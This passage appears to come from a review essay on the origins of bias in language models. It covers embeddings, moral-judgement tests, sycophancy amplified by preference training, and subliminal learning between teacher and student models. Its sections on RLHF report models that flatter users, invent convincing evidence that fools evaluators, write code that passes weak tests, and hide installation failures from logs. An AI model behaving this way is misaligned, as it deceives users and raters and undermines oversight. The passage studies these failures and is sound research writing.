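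They reproduced every human association they tested, including these:

| Association | Effect in people | Effect in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
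| Young people's names pleasant, old people's names unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

One column reflects variation between people and the other reflects variation between words, so they are on different scales. The figures for career and family therefore don't show that the embedding is more sexist than the people.

These associations almost certainly came from human text. GloVe builds its vectors from counts of which words people put near each other, and nothing else in the procedure could connect fleas with filth. It is less clear whether the embedding picked up prejudices or facts about the world, since some associations reflect both. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. The embedding's association of nurses with women therefore matches a stereotype and is also fairly accurate as a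 description of who works as a nurse.

In an earlier draft of the same work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that prejudice differs from other learned regularities in the harm it does, so no algorithm can identify it without knowledge of society. The published title omits the word "necessarily".

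### Does harmful bias follow from the design?

Resnik defends something close to the stronger version by comparing three statements about nurses. The first, that a nurse works in healthcare, is part of what the word means. The second, that nurses often wear blue at work, could have been otherwise, but nobody objects to using it to guess who is a nurse. The third is that nurses are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Resnik thinks it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess.

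He argues that a language model succeeds by capturing whatever in people's minds produces their words, including their prejudices. Word statistics do not distinguish between meaning, acceptable generalisations and unacceptable ones, so the model learns all three in the same way, and developers cannot cleanly separate the prejudice when they later try to remove it. On this view, harmful bias results from the design, and better engineering could not fix it.

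The weak point is the claim about word statistics. People write "male nurse" but hardly ever "healthcare nurse", which suggests that being female is not part of the word's meaning. They also write that one should not assume a nurse is a woman. To predict such sentences well, a model has to register some difference between the three statements. Resnik admits that a model can describe the distinction when asked, and that he has no proof that models fail to learn it.

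He replies that a model can describe a distinction without applying it. He cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American dialect. This is good evidence that a model can pass a direct test and still be prejudiced. It doesn't show that the model lacks the distinction, since people who sincerely reject a stereotype sometimes act on it too.

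Another objection is that later training can supply what word prediction leaves out, for example when raters mark down answers that assume a nurse is a woman. Resnik doubts that this changes models very deeply, and again cites Hofmann and colleagues, who concluded that training on human feedback hid the racism without removing it. Later training may also introduce biases. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models ethical dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as ethnicity, in 50,400 trials. They found biases in every model, and the open-source models had the stronger preferences for marginalised groups. Ordinary web text would not obviously produce that preference. Developers' efforts to prevent prejudice are a likely cause, although the experiment did not test this.

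Resnik's argument therefore explains well why models acquire harmful associations, but not why those associations must always determine what a model does. He also reports finding surprisingly few systematic studies of harm from biased models in actual use rather than in laboratory tests. He limits his conclusion to models that learn mainly from huge, largely unselected collections of text.

The disagreement affects what developers should do. Resnik wants models that represent a word's stable meaning separately from the circumstances in which people use it. Narayanan, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, would treat the biases as part of the language and write explicit rules about which ones a system may act on. Other researchers have tried to remove gender information from embeddings.

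### Framing, anchoring and similar errors

Psychologists have catalogued many errors of judgement other than prejudice. For example, most people choose a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate over one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are equally good. Dentella and colleagues cite experiments that found the same framing effect in language models.

When people choose differently depending on whether an outcome is described in terms of survival or mortality, the usual explanation is an aversion to loss. A model could make the same choices without having anything like that aversion. It may only have learned that writers use "survival" in more encouraging sentences than "mortality", and then continued in the same tone.

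Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 cognitive biases with 30,000 new test cases. Each test compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to a version designed to cause the bias. To test for anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number, the neutral version asks what percentage of a budget to allocate. The other version first asks whether the allocation should be more than 74 per cent. If the answers are higher after the mention of 74, the model gets a positive score, up to 1. A negative score means the answers moved in the opposite direction from the one expected in people.

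Some positive scores may not be errors. Someone who mentions 74 per cent in a real conversation often has a reason, so treating the number as a hint can be sensible. Dentella and colleagues make a similar point about framing, since a doctor may describe a treatment favourably because the alternatives are worse. They conclude that removing such biases from a model is not a neutral correction, because somebody has to decide which response is right.

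### Moral advice

People often judge harm caused by action more severely than the same harm caused by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and models. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. The models favoured inaction more than people did in the moral dilemmas, and were more altruistic than people in the conflicts over the common good.

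The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model contradicts itself if it answers "no" when asked whether the hospital should withdraw the knee injection and "no" again when asked whether the hospital should keep offering it. If the model favours withdrawal in 20 per cent of its answers to the first question and 60 per cent of its answers to the second, the 40-point difference comes entirely from the wording.

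Cheung and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas to separate this pull towards "no" from omission bias and tested another 474 people. The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. The same happened with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheung told 404 Media that the pull towards "no" was surprising because people do not show it. The models are therefore unlikely to have copied it directly from people.

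Some newer models do not show this bias. When researchers switched the order of the options and the meaning of "yes" and "no" in balanced pairs, they found a substantial effect only in the Claude models and almost none in GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Part of the effect was a tendency to choose the option printed last, whereas people typically lean towards the first. It shrank when the models reasoned at greater length. On a graded scale, the leading models also gave nearly the same moral rating however the researchers phrased the question. Much of the apparent bias therefore came from forcing a yes-or-no answer rather than from an unstable moral view.

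Earlier comparisons between models and people have the same weakness. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that previous findings about models' moral judgements are unreliable.

Two models from one company can also differ widely. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models answered 1,000 requests for advice on each dilemma. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini recommended pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the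 time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. Both models learned from human text, so training on human text alone cannot explain how much either model favours inaction.

### Test questions that the models may have seen

Philosophers have written about the trolley problem for decades, so it was almost certainly in these models' training data. The same concern applies to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas worded exactly as in earlier studies, some of them already published. Using identical wording makes the comparison with people fairer, but also makes it more likely that the dilemmas were in the training data.

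A model that saw a test question during training can appear more or less biased than it is. A textbook may explain that a 10 per cent mortality rate and a 90 per cent survival rate are the same, so a model that remembers the passage will look unbiased. The textbook may also report that most people prefer the treatment described by its survival rate, and a model that repeats this preference will look as if it shares the human error. Neither answer shows how the model would respond to two unfamiliar treatments.

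New questions, like those written by Malberg and colleagues, reduce the problem but do not remove it. A model trained on text about anchoring may recognise it in an unfamiliar setting, and tests on the web can end up in the training data of later models. Reddit dilemmas are riskier, because the training data may include the original posts and other users' verdicts.

### Exchanging the finetuning data

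Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed a strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no". The base model showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues concluded that training models to be good chatbots may introduce or amplify these biases.

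Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a rather different conclusion. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned each on both Tulu-2 and Flan, the collections of example instructions and responses that developers had used to finetune these models. If biases come from the finetuning data, models trained on the same collection should have similar biases. If they come from the base model, they should stay much the same whichever collection is used. The researchers trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, since chance can shift the scores, and measured 32 biases in every model.

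They treated each model's scores as a list of 32 numbers and asked which models lay close together. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which for each model is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to models in its own group and b its average distance to models in the other group. A score near 0 means that the grouping explains almost nothing, and a score of 1 would mean that the members of each group are identical. They also repeated the comparison with separate scores for each of 6,000 test scenarios.

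| Models grouped by | 32 biases | 6,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Finetuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

The base model affected a model's biases more than the finetuning data did. This was also true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned. But across the 32 biases, models with the same base were only about 11 per cent closer to each other than to models with the other base. Models with the same finetuning data were about 4 per cent closer to each other than to models with different finetuning data.

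The results can be partly reconciled with those for Llama. OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on the three biases that Itzhak and colleagues used to choose the models, until finetuning raised scores to as high as 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency which finetuning brings out. The base version of Llama could have such a tendency without showing it. But Centaur, which also started from Llama 3.1, did not develop the chatbot's biases, so the choice of later training clearly mattered there. Itzhak and colleagues finetuned only on example responses, whereas chatbot developers also train on people's ratings, which can introduce other faults, such as sycophancy.

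Even if the base model is the main source, its biases may not be copies of human ones. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. One result also counts against simple copying. People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, even when asked only whether the logic is valid. On one measure of this error, the developers' finetuned version of T5 scored 0.50, in the same direction as humans, while OLMo's scored −0.32, in the opposite direction. Most of the models kept the sign of their base model after the exchange. If OLMo and T5 had both simply absorbed the error from human writing, one would expect their signs to match.

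A resemblance between a model's errors and people's is weak evidence of copying unless someone varies the training text and the errors change with it. Word embeddings take little enough compute to train that researchers can run such tests, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing their biases to sources in the training data. Itzhak and colleagues considered testing large language models by pretraining the same architecture on different collections of text and then finetuning every copy identically, but rejected this as too expensive. The nearest existing approach is to train models only on text from before a chosen date, and these historical models tend to reproduce the prejudices of their period.

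## Experiments on bias passed on through human and AI feedback

Training a language model on new ratings costs far less than pretraining it on new text, so researchers can change only the ratings and see which errors result.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Suppose a patient writes that the knee injection is sure to help and asks for advice. The developer shows raters two answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the patient, and records which they prefer. To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

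P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that raters prefer either one is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two answers is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this problem, in which

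new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr).

Here β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1/β. With a reward difference of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). If the starting model agrees with the patient in 30 per cent of its answers, the result depends heavily on β:

| β | Answers that agree with the patient |
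|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters favoured agreement by only 55 to 45. Training amplifies this preference because it maximises reward rather than matching the raters' proportions. The amplification has little effect if the model is already confident. For example, a model that agrees in only 0.1 per cent of its answers would still agree in less than 1 per cent at β = 10.

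Shapira and colleagues also show that the raters' usual preference does not determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. For example, a model might have ten equally likely agreeing answers, nine of which beat the correction 55 per cent of the time, while the tenth wins only 5 per cent of the time. The average reward for agreeing is then about 0.11 lower than for correcting, and very weak training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces agreement. Strong training (β = 10) drops the tenth answer and favours the other nine. Agreement then rises from 30 to 74 per cent, although a developer who checked only the average reward would have expected it to fall.

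They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.2 would hold agreement at 30 per cent. They prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible. But the correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. It also does not remove any agreement the model had before preference training.

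### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also examined existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

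Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models make this mistake. They added a user's false belief to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore correct some false beliefs while reinforcing others.

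The best-known case outside the laboratory is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

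This is a company's diagnosis of its own product, and the update combined several changes, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that reward models favour agreement most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person shares any misconception in the question. A thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a rating of this kind.

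### Whether preference training is the main source

If raters' preferences are the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear or rise sharply when preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three model families whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, and how often it flattered or avoided challenging people who asked for personal advice. In the table, "examples" means training on example responses, and higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

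| Measure | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
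| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of only 4.2 points. The largest later increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions. It came from reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which involved no raters.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They computed the average difference between each model's internal vectors for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, then measured how far each dataset pointed in that direction. Example responses and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models had trained on 7 to 43 times as many example responses. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example responses. The preference data still favoured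 sycophancy, since the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones. The measure is uneven across models, as adding the direction to SmolLM3's vectors made its answers much more sycophantic but doing so with OLMo 3 barely changed its answers.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that many of the example responses came from commercial language models that had themselves gone through preference training. Raters who preferred agreement could therefore have made those models more sycophantic, and SmolLM3 could have learned the habit from their responses before its own preference training. The experiment shows that most of the sycophancy in these three models arose before their preference training, but it cannot rule out that human raters caused it.

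Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed up two behaviours and measured both badly. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs the model's confidence, so they separated these quantities:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer),
push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

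A model might give its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the answer a user suggests 20 per cent. The gap between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 1.1, so if the user's claim shifts the gap by 2 towards the suggested answer, the model changes its answer. If later training raises the model's own answer to 95 per cent and lowers the other to 1 per cent, the gap is 4.6 and the same shift doesn't change the answer. Counting changed answers would make the model look more independent after training, although the user's claim influences it just as much as before.

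Yao and colleagues tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. A claim placed in the prompt with the question already influenced base models' answers, and it had more influence if it came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons between claims, the direction of the difference was the same before and after further training in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect comes from the mention of an answer rather than deference to its source. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, shifted answers at least half as much as a professor's endorsement.

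The tendency to back down in conversation developed differently. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that the team could test mostly kept their answers. Every further-trained version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, even at equal confidence. In Tülu 3, training on example responses caused most of this tendency and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage. When the user also suggested another answer, OLMo 2 switched to it on every question where it had been most confident.

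Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandon correct answers, which seems to contradict this. However, their simulated users offered justifications and citations, whereas the bare objection in the other study contained no argument. If someone in a text cites evidence, a base model may well continue the text by accepting that evidence. Yang and colleagues also judged free-form replies instead of reading probabilities for single letters. Both studies used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for their main results, so neither shows what happened inside much larger commercial systems.

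### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

An attentive rater can notice when a model is wrong to agree. It would be worse if training on approval taught a model to make errors that raters miss. Kumar and Garrabrant described this danger without measuring it, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported measurements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They trained another model to write programs. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded this model when a program passed its two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people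 in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers written before and after this training. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

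| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so that the trained version was not judged on harder ones. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

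After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the earlier version's wrong programs usually failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flaw in the reward explains much of the effect.

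A probing method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval. The experiment used small models and hurried judges, and a patient expert would miss fewer errors. But developers also collect most preference data from people in a hurry.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

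More time would not help a rater who cannot see the relevant facts. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an AI assistant that installs software. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of it.

In an example with invented values, a failure with a visible error is worth −4 to the user, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. A rater who sees a clean log, with no error message, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it attempted nothing. The clean log therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6. The rater prefers it to the visible error, and the assistant learns in training to hide its failures. The preference would reverse if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than two-thirds.

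A rater who is too suspicious causes a different fault. If silence normally means success but the rater doubts it, the assistant learns to print long reports that the user does not want. Lang and colleagues call this wasteful self-advertisement "overjustification" and call hiding failures "deceptive inflation". They prove that the policy that looks best to the rater must show at least one of these faults if it is not actually the best and the policy that is actually best does not look best to the rater. The proof assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation.

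Training that accounts for the rater's beliefs can partly correct for their limited view. In small simulations with artificial raters, Lang and colleagues found that ordinary training went wrong in all four test settings, while this version found the best policy in three. But it can't recover information that is missing from what the rater sees. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater would mind the suppression.

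*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to withhold information, for example if the person makes more mistakes with complete information.

In the knee injection case, the instrumental policy will be rewarded without anyone concealing anything, because doctors who have never seen the failed trials will sincerely reward the answer that recommends the injection.

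### Traces of particular raters

Some habits that raters pass on to models are harmless, which makes them useful for tracing the influence of their feedback. Language models became known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate", which, like AlphaZero's chess openings, are a choice that the task leaves open. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that a Llama model used more after training on human feedback, then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants tended to prefer the versions with them. Juzek and Ward point out that raters and users may expect different vocabulary.

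Developers often check ratings by asking several people to judge the same pair, which reduces errors from individual carelessness. If three raters each make a mistake 20 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 10.4 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but their perfect agreement makes the data look more reliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may cause such shared errors, which the usual agreement checks do not fix.

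### Values that come from the reward model itself

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has already been trained on a large amount of text before it is trained on any ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether this earlier training affects the model's scores. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer.

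Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". In an earlier comparison of two models that one developer had trained on the same preferences, the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" highest and the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" highest.

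To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the ratings, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and training settings for both. The two reward models ended up with different values, though they should have matched if the ratings alone determined the rewards. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training on about 77,000 comparisons, and then persisted. In further runs, it took around 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after that many.

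The same contrast appeared in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. To find the words on which two models differ most, the team used the score

½(p + q) · (ln q − ln p),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give a word. If they give "Freedom" 10 and 40 per cent, it scores 0.35. A meaningless token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger ratio, but its score is practically zero because neither model would ever say it. For Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes.

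The experiment shows that the difference came from the starting models, but not what caused it. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, tokenizer and size as well as in training text, and any of these could have caused it. Itzhak and colleagues faced the same difficulty with OLMo and T5. Preferring love to freedom is also not an error. Pretraining can influence the finished system twice, because both factors in the formula old probability × e^(βr) come from pretrained models.

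### A strong student with a weak supervisor

A starting model with this much influence might also help by resisting bad ratings. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the fallible human. They trained a much stronger model on the small model's labels, including the mistakes, and measured how much of the possible improvement over the small model it still achieved. For example, if the small model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model would score 90 per cent with correct labels but scores 75 per cent with the small model's labels, it has achieved half of the possible improvement.

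On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. It did not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes, presumably because it could already tell the answers apart better. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

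Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. A small model's errors are partly arbitrary, while a model trained on human text has already learned the mistakes people make. In the knee injection case, the strong student would already have learned the doctors' opinion before it received any labels, so it would need very little further training to repeat it.

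### Replacing the raters with AI

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for methods that take feedback from explicit rules or from other models. The best known is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers harmful requests, then criticises and revises its answers using a written principle, and the developers train it on the revisions. In the second stage, a model chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developers use many such choices to train a reward model, as they would use human ratings.

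The original method removed human ratings of harm, but much human input remained. People wrote the sixteen or so principles, the worked examples and many of the harmful requests. The process began with an assistant already trained on human ratings of helpfulness, and the developers kept using these ratings alongside the AI's ratings of harm.

Self-Align, the method in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, goes further. It has four stages:

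1. A base model invents a varied set of requests.
2. The same model answers them after reading the principles and a few demonstrations.
3. The developers train the model on its own answers, so that it no longer needs the principles in front of it.
4. A last round of training corrects answers that are too short or evasive.

People wrote fewer than 300 lines, made up of 16 principles, 5 demonstrations and fewer than 200 sample requests. The resulting assistant outperformed some systems that had relied on much more annotation. But those lines guided LLaMA-65b, a base model trained on more than a trillion tokens of mostly human text, and the model's understanding of the principles came from that text. If told to recommend only effective treatments, a model trained on textbooks that praised the knee injection would still recommend it, because it would have learned that the injection works.

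AI judges also have biases that don't involve questions of fact. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) measured several. In one test, judges compared two similar answers, then compared them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65 per cent of the pairs, and an early version of Claude for only 24 per cent. When the verdicts differed, the judges mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Another test padded answers with rephrased copies of their own list items. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer in 91 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 9 per cent. GPT-4 and Claude also appeared to favour their own answers, but there was too little data to be certain.

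Those judges are long obsolete, and GPT-4's better results suggest that stronger models resist crude padding. But length still affected how models judged more ordinary answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues reported that one model's win rate was 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was asked to be wordy. Some of that difference may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. After a statistical adjustment for length, the range narrowed to 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

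An AI judge's preference for its own output is harder to adjust for. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the better models could recognise their own summaries, the more strongly they favoured them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour other models trained on text the judges had written. This matters because developers often use one family of models both to write training examples and to rate the results. A model trained only on text up to 1930 picked up modern habits from an AI judge.

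Developers can cancel a judge's preference for the first answer by showing each pair in both orders, and can control for length by comparing answers of equal length. Neither precaution helps if the judge and the model it rates learned from the same medical textbooks, because both will favour the injection whatever the order or length of the answers.

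## Experiments on traits passed between models through unrelated data

When one model writes training text for another, developers can search that text for an inherited error and delete it, but this may not stop the new model from acquiring the error. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from training data with no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Suppose that a model which favours the knee injection writes exercises for a new model, and the hospital's engineers remove every exercise about knees, injections or pain, leaving only arithmetic. The experiments involved simpler preferences than this one, but they raise the possibility that the new model could still pick up the doctors' opinion from the arithmetic.

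### A favourite animal in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt (an instruction at the start of the conversation) telling it that it loves a particular animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used cats. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers such as 378, 232, 489, 550, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then finetuned a student, a second copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never received the instruction about cats. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

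In the original experiment with owls, students named the owl 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B. The share of answers naming the cat rose from 2 per cent to an average of 67.7 per cent over six runs. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that finetuning can shift a model's preferences even when the teacher has none, so a fair comparison requires control students trained on numbers the same model wrote without the instruction.

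The numbers might allude to cats in ways a simple filter misses, such as using nine for a cat's nine lives. Blank and colleagues had another language model look for such allusions, including letter codes that spell "cat", and the preference still passed to the student. Cloud and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that involved no language. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student trained only to match those three outputs recognised more than half of the test digits, compared with the tenth expected from guessing.

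Other capable models mostly did not learn the preference for cats from the numbers, which suggests that the numbers do not contain a general code for cats. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same numbers, the share of answers naming the cat changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model named the cat in 1.2 per cent of its answers, less often than before training.

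### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the inputs were. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error penalty. Suppose that training has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. Its output on some input then differs from the starting model's output by about JΔ_T, where J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that takes one gradient step of size η to match the teacher's output changes its own parameters by

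Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²,

which cannot be negative. The two changes therefore never point in opposite directions. The product is zero only if the teacher's change makes no difference to its outputs on those inputs.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, a and b. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its owl score is a. Training raises the teacher's a by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one training step toward that output raises the student's a and b by 0.1 each. The student's owl score therefore rises by 0.1, although it was trained only on numbers. If another network had the same number output but an owl score of −a, the same training would lower its owl score.

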